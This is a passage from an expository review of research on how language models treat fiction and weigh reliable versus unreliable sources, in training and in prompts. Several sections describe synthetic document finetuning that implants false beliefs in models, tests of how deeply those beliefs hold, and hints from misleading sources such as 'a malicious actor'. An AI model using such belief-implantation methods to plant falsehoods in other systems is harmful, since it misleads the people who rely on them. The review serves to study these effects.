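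The researchers also could not inspect the models' training text, so they treated fame as a sign of familiarity and checked it against the probabilities the models assigned to the words.

### Telling a story and playing a part

In these tests, the fiction was a list of statements. A chatbot more often meets it as a story that a user requests or as a part that it plays itself, and a January 2026 study found that the two have very different effects. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, examined Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and trained a probe on its activations at the word "yes" or "no" to predict whether that answer was correct. They summarised the probe's scores φ as a margin:

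$$\text{margin}=\sum_i \left[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\right]$$

Here a⁺ is the correct answer to question q and a⁻ is the wrong one. The margin is positive when the probe gives correct answers higher factuality scores than wrong ones, and negative in the reverse case.

The researchers' first probe failed when a prompt announced that it was "opposite day" and gave some reversed answers: the margin turned negative. The probe had perhaps learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day questions to the training data, so that the probe had to detect something that stayed the same in both settings.

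They then replayed written conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the chatbot discussed its own consciousness. In another, it taught the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions about the topic of the conversation it turned negative. Gemma's answers changed as well:

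| Questions | With no earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% correct | 95% | 95% |
| What the model is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | Not tested | 0% |

Explicit stories moved the margin much less than the conversations did. The margin hardly changed when the earlier conversation was a user asking for a story and the model writing one about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model also named Gemma had a somewhat larger effect.

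Lewis's remark that a storyteller pretends to report known facts suggests a reason. In the role-play, the model was still pretending when it was asked "Do you experience qualia?", so the question could have been meant for the character, and "yes" would then be correct inside the fiction. The sun story had ended before the test question, so that question came from outside the fiction. On this reading, the model took the role-play question to have Lewis's prefix, rather than mistaking fiction for fact.

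In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with each speaker. These rapid reversals fit a change of role better than a loss of knowledge. But when the researchers added a turn in which the chatbot from the chakras conversation reviewed and criticised its own answers, the margin only partly recovered. Either part of the role remained after the review, or the conversation had changed something besides the role.

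*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realized it. The probe's margin can't distinguish the two, because a probe that responds to the role will give the same reading in both cases. The margin also can't show that the model used what the probe detected, because the probe read the activations after the answer had appeared.

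The comparison between stories and roles is based on two stories and a handful of conversations. The effect may also depend on model size, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma changed in a similar way but the 4-billion-parameter one hardly changed.

### What novels teach a model about Wikipedia

Novels contain information about how people talk and behave, so a model that ignored fiction to keep fictional claims out of its factual answers would lose a good deal. To find out what novels contribute, Roland and So trained two BERT models on 2 billion words each. They trained one only on Wikipedia and the other on a mix of three-quarters Wikipedia and one-quarter novels. They then hid words in articles that neither model had been trained on.

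The Wikipedia-only model predicted 65% of the hidden words correctly, and the one trained with novels predicted 63%. The second model was still consistently better at about two dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "could", "know" and "want", but worse at some first names, such as Michelle and Ronnie. Choosing the right pronoun often requires keeping track of a person over several sentences, and novels provide many examples of this.

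Training on novels seems to help partly because some Wikipedia passages resemble novels. For example, the model trained with novels was better at predicting the first part of "wouldn't", which appeared in the test articles only inside quotation marks. A context-weighted mixture would produce this pattern, because the model would use what it had learned about speech to predict quotations in an encyclopedia article.

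Roland and So also had each model generate sentences without a prompt. The Wikipedia-only model produced lines about elections in British India and a single that peaked at number 22. Of fifty sentences sampled from the other model, about half contained dialogue and another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions. The printed examples read like lines from popular novels rather than a blend of novel and encyclopedia. Fiction made up a quarter of the training text and seems overrepresented in the sample, but fifty sentences from an indirect sampling method are too few to measure this.

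BERT is a small, old model, and the experiment tested how well it handled language, not which claims it treated as true. Still, the result shows that training on fiction can improve predictions about factual text. A useful discount would therefore have to apply to a story's claims about the world without affecting what else the model learns from fiction.

### A learned fact or a general discount?

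Qwen3-8B could have reached its near-perfect score on famous fiction without applying a general discount to fiction. Many articles state that Hogwarts is a school in a series of novels, and a model can learn this the same way it learns that Paris is in France. A general discount would also have to work for a story that nobody has written about.

Training a model to predict text doesn't guarantee that it will separate claims made in fiction from facts about the world. Suppose a novel mentions that a real bridge opened in 1911, when it actually opened in 1923. The model can predict the rest of the novel equally well whether it stores 1911 as a fact about the bridge or as a fact about the novel. The distinction only helps it predict other text, such as a history of the city that gives 1923. Famous stories have plenty of commentary that separates their claims from the facts. For a forgotten novel,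 the model would have to rely on having learned from other novels that details in fiction often don't reappear in factual writing.

An experiment could tell these possibilities apart by training one copy of a model on short stories and another on news reports that contain the same invented details. Each detail would appear equally often in both sets, and no document would say that anything was made up. The details would have to be ordinary, such as the year a bridge was built, so that their content didn't suggest they were invented. The researchers would then ask about the story and, separately, about the bridge.

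A copy of the model that generally discounts claims in fiction would give the invented date when asked about the story, but not when asked about the bridge. A copy that had learned the date as fact would give it in both cases, as the copy trained on news should. Two more copies could be trained to separate the effects of style and labels, one on novelistic prose labelled as a true account and the other on news-style prose labelled as an extract from a novel.

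In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Gemma base models on documents about invented events, written as news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other ordinary web text. The models became better at multiple-choice questions about those events, even though the questions weren't in the training data.

However, the models improved almost as much on questions about invented events that the researchers had left out of the training. Some of the gain therefore came from learning what such documents tend to contain rather than particular facts. Any comparison of stories with news would also need to include questions about events left out of the training, because otherwise a difference in style could be mistaken for a difference in belief.

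*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested labels more explicit than "fiction". It used synthetic document finetuning to teach models false claims. The documents opened with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In one version, the notice also listed the false details. These labels weakened belief in egregious claims but made no difference to more plausible ones, even when the warnings were more prominent.

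Presenting a text as fiction is a weaker sign that its claims are false than an explicit notice saying so, since much of the information about the world in novels is true. If a model absorbs a plausible claim despite such a notice, it would probably absorb one from a short story too. This evidence is indirect, because a notice takes up a few lines while a story's style is present in every sentence, and because training on many documents about one claim is very different from seeing a detail once in a novel.

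Sutradhar and Roger found conditions under which a model can learn to confine false claims to a particular context. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false claims, each preceded by the claim in a "facts" tag. After training on these documents alone, the model accepted false claims at a rate of 0.56 even when the prompt contained no tag. They then added ordinary questions with answers from the original model, some with no tag and some with an empty or irrelevant one. At a low enough learning rate, the model's belief in false claims without the tag stayed at its original level. Its reality separation for invented names was 0.842, compared with 0.620 after training on a single untagged claim.

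The model learned from the added questions how to answer outside the tagged context, just as it can learn from a history of the city how to answer questions about the novel's bridge outside the story. By the same reasoning, an assistant should be more likely to repeat a plausible falsehood from a forgotten novel than one from a Sherlock Holmes story.

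## Whether models learn more from reliable sources during training

Like fiction, forums, advertisements and careless websites contain many false claims about the world, and these often contradict better sources on the same subject. Suppose nine forum pages say that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds, and one encyclopedia page says that it lasts months. A model that only counted repetitions would mostly learn the forum's figure, while one that learned more from reliable sources would give the encyclopedia extra weight, even though the training penalty works the same way on both texts.

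### Copies, attribution and belief

A model could favor the encyclopedia's claims without weighing sources itself, because developers already weigh them when they assemble the training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways developers do this. Some use a small classifier to pick pages that resemble Wikipedia, while others have a large language model score each page for educational value. Both methods change how many copies of a claim the training text contains.

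A model can also learn which claims appear in which sources. Under the context-weighted mixture, it continues an encyclopedia article with "months" and a forum thread with "three seconds". What it has learned about these sources doesn't determine how it will continue a text that resembles neither.

The remaining possibility is that a document from a reliable source changes the model's answers more than a document from an unreliable one. A model "believes" a claim, in the sense used here, if it treats the claim as true when it answers related questions. As a rough model, let n be the number of documents that make a claim and w the weight of each one. In a context that favours neither source, the probability of the encyclopedia's figure is then

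$$p(\text{months})=\frac{n_e w_e}{n_e w_e+n_f w_f}$$

where e stands for the encyclopedia and f for the forum. With equal weights, this gives 1/10, or 10%. If developers include the encyclopedia page three times, the probability rises to 3/12, or 25%. It would also rise to 25% if the page appeared once but had three times the weight. The final answer therefore can't show whether the model weighs sources. To find out, researchers have to keep the number of documents equal and ask their questions in wording that doesn't point to either source.

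### When nothing marks the source

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main corpora, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Both solutions had the same format, so only the mathematics distinguished them. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another every error on a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

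Comparing the right answer with one wrong answer would be misleading here. If a random error can take ten forms, a model that only matches frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so it seems to strongly prefer the truth. Krestnikov therefore compared the right answer with every error that the program generating the corpus could have produced. On this measure, a model that only matches frequencies would score 50% on both corpora.

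A model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the right answer when the errors in its training data were random, but only 48.8% when they followed a rule. The second figure rose to 49.3% for answers of equal length. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed a similar difference. This is probably because a model can learn to predict errors that follow a rule but not random ones. When Krestnikov used one digit of the problem to determine which error appeared, so that a model could learn to predict it, the right answer's share fell to about 44%.

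The model usually favored a false rule when most of the solutions followed it. It gave the false answer the higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors influenced the model less than their frequency would suggest. With four random errors for every right answer, the right answer still got 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency.

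Models treated consistent falsehoods in ordinary prose the same way. Krestnikov swapped names throughout half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the original paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs. The exception was another arithmetic corpus with a single false rule, which changed only the first multiplication. There, models preferred the right answer 55.6% of the time, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

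### Two meaningless tags

None of these documents was marked with its source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) added such a marker and tested whether it changed what a model learned from later documents. They use the term *implicit meta-learning* for an effect in which a model learns during training which kinds of document help it predict other text, and then learns more from new documents of those kinds.

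They gave 4,000 famous people random strings as aliases, and wrote "definitions" that linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings, so the model could not have known either tag from its earlier training. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, in two stages:

| Stage | Tag | Example of a definition | Questions about the alias in training |
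|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | Answers fit Cleopatra |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Answers never fit Socrates |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

In the first stage, the model saw question-and-answer pairs such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". The definition of xyz helped predict these answers, but the definition of abc did not help predict answers to questions about abc. The second stage introduced new aliases for new people, with equal numbers of definitions under each tag and no questions. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases.

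The model answered more accurately about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. Its training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition, so a failure to memorise the others doesn't explain the difference. The test questions contained no tags, so the model couldn't have used their wording to choose a source. The experiment therefore comes close to isolating the weight w.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant, and it appeared across 20 runs with different random strings. The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. In a variant where each tag was right half the time, the model didn't distinguish between them. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition fitted the questions it had seen.

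In the second stage, some definitions carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain it. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did learn more from definitions with the reliable tag.

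### How a tag could change learning

The effect became noticeable in Pythia models at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. Prior knowledge partly explains this, because a model that hasn't learned that Socrates lived in Greece can't identify an answer placing him in Britain as wrong. But implicit meta-learning doesn't require a large language model or knowledge of history. The researchers also found a weak effect in a tiny network trained from scratch on number puzzles, and another in a network that classified images of digits.

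Learning to read one tag as "is" and the other as "is not" probably doesn't fully explain the tags' effect on the model. When the researchers used those actual words in the definitions, the "is" statements had more effect on questions that asked for a name, but not on questions about attributes such as the country where the person had lived. The random tags affected both kinds of question.

Another possibility is that the model stores which tag an alias had and does not use the definition if the tag was unreliable. In the main experiment, the definitions put the tag before the alias, and a probe on the model's activations during test questions could not identify which tag had introduced the alias. A probe could identify the tag when the definitions put the alias first. The model in the main experiment was therefore probably not retrieving the tag when it answered.

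 In the main experiment the tag came first and the probe failed, so the model was probably not recalling the tag when it answered.

The researchers' preferred explanation concerns the *gradient*, the direction in which training on an example changes the network's internal numbers. If the model takes a small training step of size η on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by about

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\; g_q\cdot g_d$$

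where g_d is the gradient of the definition's loss and g_q that of the question's loss. The more closely the two gradients point in the same direction, the more the definition helps with the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this for the second-stage definitions before the model had trained on any of them. The gradients already matched better for definitions with the reliable tag. The first stage had therefore left the network in a state where learning from that tag carried over more to the questions.

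It is less clear why training produces such a state. Earlier theory suggests that updating on small batches of examples favours networks in which different examples' gradients agree. As this predicts, the effect weakened as batches grew and practically disappeared when one batch held nearly the whole dataset. However, the model also did worse on everything with large batches, so the test doesn't settle whether the theory explains the effect.

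### Newspapers against novels

Real documents rarely carry a tag that always shows whether they are reliable, but their style offers weaker clues. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether these clues matter when documents disagree. They invented 1,000 people, each with two conflicting sets of facts, such as different birth dates and universities. Each set appeared in five short biographies, with a different style for each set. They trained LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on all the biographies, then checked which version of each fact it assigned a higher probability in a plain sentence. Because both versions appeared equally often, a model that relied only on frequency would favour each style half the time.

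| Favoured style | Conflicting style | Facts on which the favoured style won |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |

The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in the Pythia series, and two Chinese models showed it for Chinese text.

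The plain test sentences may have resembled newspaper prose, in which case the context-weighted mixture would explain the result, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with sentences in the style of a novel. The model still favored newspapers over novels on 64.8% of facts. Its preference for newspapers fell from 80% to 57% on birth dates but rose from 64% to 84% on university subjects. The wording of the test sentences clearly affects individual answers, even if it doesn't explain the overall preference.

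Formal prose may also be easier to learn from. LLaMA2 learned facts faster from newspaper and scientific styles even when no documents contradicted each other. A sentence that begins "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803" surrounds the date with irrelevant words, which may make the fact harder to learn. The faster learning alone therefore doesn't show that the model treats newspapers as more reliable.

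### Forty thousand documents for one false claim

*Believe It or Not* provides the main evidence against a large effect of apparent reliability. It used synthetic document finetuning, the method that made Qwen3-8B more likely to accept invented names as real. The researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then proposed types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, came up with ideas for each type, and wrote and revised the documents. For each claim, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

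The 24 false claims ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer turning down a new league, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers tested three aspects of what they call *belief depth*.

The researchers tested *generality* with tasks that used the claim indirectly. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. To test *robustness*, they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The models generally passed both kinds of test, except on the most absurd claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false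 when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

A system prompt asserting the same claims also affected how the model did related tasks, but the model often changed its answers under pressure. Training on documents had a more lasting effect. In a separate test with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of extra thinking did not consistently weaken the implanted claims.

The third aspect was the model's internal representations. The researchers trained a probe to separate true from false answers to general knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. For most of them, the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. But a claim that the probe classifies as true can still differ from genuine knowledge in some other way.

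In a stricter test, researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They trained new probes on these claims and on 20 others that they had not implanted, leaving out one subject at a time to test the probes on. The probes picked out most of the false claims, but failed on all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five about plausible earlier events. Even where a probe succeeded, this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claim, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected those words.

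### Famous names made no difference

The researchers then had Claude rewrite the documents to change how credible they looked. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to invented but believable ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility. Llama was about equally likely to treat the claims as true in all three cases.

A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday wording, which lowered belief somewhat on some tests. The drop was largest on a test that gives the model highly technical descriptions of the true and false worlds. Everyday wording may have lowered belief there because it matched the test less well, rather than because it made the source look less expert. The rewriting also made many documents more generic.

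Other changes mattered more. When the researchers took poor documents and made them either more consistent with the description of the false world or more direct in stating the claim, the model's belief in the claim rose substantially. Making the documents more realistic, for instance by removing placeholders such as "[Name Here]", had much less effect. A wider variety of documents hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it made the model apply the claim much more often in tasks that relied on it indirectly.

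### Why the results differ

The two studies used very different clues. In the main tag experiment, a random string predicted perfectly whether a definition would be useful. The name of a famous university is a far weaker clue because it also appears in advertisements, novels and conspiracy theories, so a model could have learned to weigh sources and still reasonably ignore it. Text is less likely to resemble a newspaper article by accident, which may be why Li and colleagues found an effect with natural text.

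The number of documents could also have hidden an effect of removing credible names. In *Believe It or Not*, belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and belief in the more plausible claims was already high by 10,000. If removing every credible name halved the weight of each document, the 40,000 documents would count as 20,000, still twice as many as a plausible claim needs. The weight would have to fall by more than three-quarters before belief in such a claim dropped noticeably.

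This can't explain everything, because belief on the test with technical descriptions was still rising between 10,000 and 40,000 documents, so it had room to change. The everyday wording lowered belief on that test, but removing the institutions did not. If credible names have any effect on this test, it is probably small.

All 40,000 synthetic documents also supported the same claim, so any opposing evidence came from the model's earlier training. Each version of the documents had the same level of credibility throughout, and a model may need to see credible and less credible documents side by side before the difference matters. The second stage of the tag experiment mixed both tags, though it also contained no contradictions, since each new alias had only one definition.

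A better comparison would train a model on perhaps 4,000 documents about an invented event, half giving one date and half another. Apart from the date, the two halves would differ only in their apparent source. Repeating the experiment with the dates swapped would show whether the model's answer depended on the source or on one date being more plausible.

### Labelling sources in pretraining

All these studies except Krestnikov's mainly trained models that had already been pretrained on a large corpus. Other researchers have added source labels during pretraining, when a model could learn over billions of tokens which sources are useful.

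In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) mixed useful facts with junk that made up seven-eighths of the training data. The junk greatly reduced how much useful knowledge the model stored, unless training went on for much longer. Starting each useful document with a special token, similar to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, recovered part of the loss. With the token, a model trained on the mixed data stored about as much after seeing each useful fact 300 times as a model trained without junk did after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them. However, the useful facts in their setup were those that appeared repeatedly, and the junk wasn't a less accurate source on the same subjects. The experiment therefore shows that a model can prioritise some documents, but doesn't test whether it prioritises accurate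 ones.

Gao and colleagues trained models on real web pages, putting each page's domain name in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They left the name out for the last 10% so that the models would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

Users could also change the model's accuracy by putting a domain name in the prompt. The model answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with no domain name, 53.6% with that of the forum 4chan, and 60.9% with that of the trivia site Fact Monster. The same trained model produced all three scores, so the differences show that it had learned what different sites are like, but not that it had learned more from the better ones.

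The gain in training efficiency was just as large when Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, so it didn't depend on recognisable names such as Wikipedia's. This is compatible with implicit meta-learning, since the implicit meta-learning experiment also used random strings as tags. But Gao and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that labels help a model organise its training text by source without assessing quality.

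*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while quality scores made no noticeable difference. This suggests that models don't benefit mainly from learning which pages to discount, because a direct label of quality should then help at least as much as an address.

Those scores had only three levels, because the dataset already excluded low-scoring pages. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of score with steps at least ten times finer, and it saved about as many tokens as web addresses did. Using both together gave no lasting extra benefit. However, the scores rated how educational a page was, and a page can be educational in style but still contain errors. Although the token saving was large, the difference in ability was modest. After the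 full training run, the average test score was 47.3% with fine quality scores and 46.7% without any labels.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) found that labels can also make models worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short passage, at least when the models are trained on artificial languages. In terms of the mixture formula, a model that always receives the source z gets less practice at estimating p(z|x) from the text.

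### Reliability as agreement

A model has no independent way to check which sources are accurate. Li and colleagues propose that it learns which kinds of text agree with the rest of its training data. To test this, they added invented newspaper names to biographies and divided the newspapers into two groups. For some of the people described, they included neutral documents that supported one group's version of the facts. For the others, the training data contained only one biography from each group, and the two disagreed.

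When the neutral documents supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference between the groups' claims about people without supporting documents. When nine out of ten neutral documents supported one group, the model favoured that group's claims about those people too. It could learn this preference even when both groups used the same newspaper name and differed only in whether the issue number was above or below 1,000.

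LLaMA2 had learned to prefer newspaper style in its original training. Li and colleagues then found that this preference disappeared when extra documents supported newspapers and novels equally. When nine out of ten supported the novels, the model came to prefer the novels' claims. This is the best evidence that formal prose wasn't simply easier to learn from, because the styles themselves hadn't changed.

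A model can therefore use repetition to weigh sources. If a source often agrees with other text on some subjects, the model can give it more weight on a new one. This would help with an isolated mistake on a forum, but much less with a popular myth, because sources that repeat the myth also agree with one another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead models in this way. The single encyclopedia page on goldfish would gain more weight only if encyclopedias had agreed with most other text on other subjects.

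## How models weigh sources quoted in the prompt

A user can paste an encyclopedia page and a forum thread about goldfish into a prompt and say where each came from. The model still has to determine how much each source should affect its answer. Chatbots that search the web do this constantly, with pages that vary widely in quality.

### What good weighting would look like

Bayes' rule sets a standard for cases where the model knows how accurate a source is. Suppose a question has four options and the source picks the right one with probability r. When the source is wrong, it picks each of the three wrong options equally often. If it names option X, the odds of X against any other option Y should change by the factor

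$$\frac{P(\text{names X}\mid \text{X is right})}{P(\text{names X}\mid \text{Y is right})}=\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

When a question has four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so the odds of the option it names should be multiplied by 1, which changes nothing. For a source that is right 95% of the time, the factor is 57. For a source that is never right, the factor is 0, and its opinion is useful because it rules out the option it names.

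A source's support for an option multiplies the model's starting odds for that option by a factor that depends on the source's reliability. If all four options were equally likely at the start, a source that is right 95% of the time raises the option it supports to 95%. If the model had given that option only 1%, the same source raises it to about 37%, so the model shouldn't always choose the option that a good source supports.

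The kind of mistake a source tends to make also matters. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives a general version of the formula, which divides r/(1−r) by the probability that a mistaken source would make this particular mistake. If a source that is right 95% of the time named X every time it was wrong, the factor would be 19 instead of 57.

A source's report is also limited by what the source knows. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a game in which the model must work out which of two urns a chip came from. A reporter draws another chip and announces its colour, truthfully 80% of the time, so the report can multiply the odds by at most 4. If 70% of the chips in one urn are red and 30% in the other, a report of "red" multiplies the odds of the mostly red urn by only 1.6.

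### Hints from a source that is never right

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues tested three small reasoning models on multiple-choice exam questions. They added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)", choosing the option regardless of whether it was correct. In other versions, the opinion came from the user's friend or dog. To estimate probabilities, they had Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B answer each of 800 questions 500 times with each hint and 500 times without one.

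On average, the professor's opinion multiplied the odds of the named option by about 47 in Qwen and 31 in Gemma. The dog's opinion multiplied them by 11 and 8. The factor was roughly the same whether the model had given the option a 10% or a 90% chance beforehand, and the ratios between the other options hardly changed. Bayes' rule prescribes both patterns, so the models combined the opinions with their prior probabilities in the right form, but they gave the dog's opinion far too much weight.

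Kawada and Kellis found a different pattern in nine models that answered arithmetic questions without reasoning first. Whenever anyone proposed an answer, these models gave less weight to their own, raising their original odds to a power between 0.20 and 0.65. At a power of 0.4, odds of 9 to 1 for a model's own answer would fall to 2.4 to 1 before the model weighed the proposed answer. The results may differ because of the reasoning or the tasks.

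The dog's accuracy is open to argument, so Guo and colleagues also tested a source whose accuracy was stated in the prompt. The prompt described an independent predictor that is correct with a given probability and otherwise picks one of the three incorrect options with equal probability. It then gave the predictor's answer. They tested each model on 200 questions, varying only the stated accuracy. The table converts the average shifts in log-odds into factors that multiply the odds.

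| Stated accuracy | Correct factor | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 17 | 5.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 13 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 15 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 18 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 57 | 54 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 297 | 74 | 7.0 |
| 100% | No limit | 82 | 8.2 |

At 25% accuracy, the prediction contains no information, but Qwen still chose the named option 85% of the time, up from 49% without a hint, and Gemma chose it 72% of the time, up from 49%. At 0% accuracy, the named option is certainly wrong, yet Qwen chose it 79% of the time and Gemma 73%.

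The models' response also didn't rise steadily with the predictor's accuracy. Both models moved further towards a predictor with 1% accuracy than towards one with 5%, and Gemma moved further towards a predictor that is never right than towards one that is right half the time. Between 5% and 95% accuracy, the correct factor grows 361-fold, but Qwen's grew about fourfold and Gemma's by half. With a few hundred answers per question, the method can't measure extremely long odds, so it understates the largest shifts. This can't explain the large factors at 25% accuracy and below.

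Qwen's factor at 95% is almost exactly right. An experiment that used only good sources would have concluded that Qwen weighs them well.

Qwen and Gemma could both move away from an option when the hint rejected it. After "A professor thinks the answer is not (C)", the odds of C fell by a factor of 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. A predictor with 0% accuracy that names C rules it out even more firmly, but using that fact takes another step of inference, which on average the models didn't make.

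The models discounted a hint more when the prompt openly called its source untrustworthy than when it gave the source a low accuracy figure. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" multiplied the odds of the hinted answer by a little over 1.5 in both models. This was much less than the factor for a hint from the dog, but it should have been below 1. Placing the hints inside a mock page from a question-and-answer site raised the dog's factor in Gemma from about 7 to 24. After a warning was added that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer, the dog's factor was still about 5 in Gemma and 3 in Qwen, and the professor's was about 8 and 6.

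Reward training could create such a habit. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on an artificial task with two sources, one of which carried no information, and then rewarded it equally for following either. It learned to follow the useless source too, though less than the informative one. This happens because, at the optimum of reward training, a reward R for naming the hinted option adds R/β to its log-odds, however uninformative the source is. With this experiment's values, that multiplies the odds by about 5. The result shows how training could produce the effect, but it doesn't establish that Qwen or Gemma acquired it this way.

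### Stated reliability in larger models

The models in those tests had at most about 3 billion parameters, and some larger models do respond when told how accurate a source has been. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues gave six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters a source's estimate of a coin's chance of heads, and told them the source had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. The models then saw sixteen tosses. A good reasoner would discount the estimate from the start and drop it once the tosses contradicted it. Only Qwen3-32B did both. Llama-3.1-8B treated the estimate as fixed when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, but revised it when asked about the next toss.

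*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) gave newer models a description of a task, a statement of its reliability, and some examples. When the stated reliability was 50%, GPT-6 Sol, Gemma 4 31B and a reasoning version of Qwen3.5 9B came close to averaging two predictions, one that assumed the description applied and one that assumed it didn't. The examples influenced both predictions but didn't change their equal weighting.

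These models therefore used the stated figure, which Gemma 4-E2B barely did. But examples that fit the description should raise its weight, and examples that don't should lower it. This is one of the few results in which models come close to plain averaging, and it concerns two hypotheses about the prompt, not the contents of the training text.

### Professors, physicians and hearsay

When the prompt doesn't state how accurate a source is, a model has to infer this from the source's description. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on algebra, law and medicine, with endorsements from people at four levels of expertise in each field. In medicine, the endorsers were a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a board-certified physician.

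DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly when no one in the prompt endorsed an answer. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 points when a physician did, and the physician's endorsement also made the model more confident. When a physician endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose by 38 points.

A good reasoner would also give more weight to the physician, though Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias. A model that is right 54% of the time should usually defer to a physician who is right 90% of the time, and it will then be wrong whenever the physician is. The models ranked the sources sensibly, but the results can't show that they gave the top ones too much weight, because the prompts didn't state how accurate anyone was.

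The researchers also report that reasoning models were no more resistant than others, but they read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without letting the models write out any reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that do reason. On the algebra questions, the models' unaided accuracy was 18–36%, and several became more accurate after a wrong endorsement, so many of those answers were probably close to guesses.

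Models usually give less weight to a vague source than to established information, as they should. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models for the probability of a conclusion, such as that it has rained when the ground is wet and people carry umbrellas. The models then received a new fact, such as a water-splashing festival nearby, introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the second wording moved the probability 2 to 9 points less, a modest discount given that typical movements were 16 to 29 points. In several set-ups, hearsay also moved the probability in the wrong direction more often, which a simple discount would not cause. Nobody has established how large the discount should be for these sentences.

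### Misjudging a source or not using the judgement

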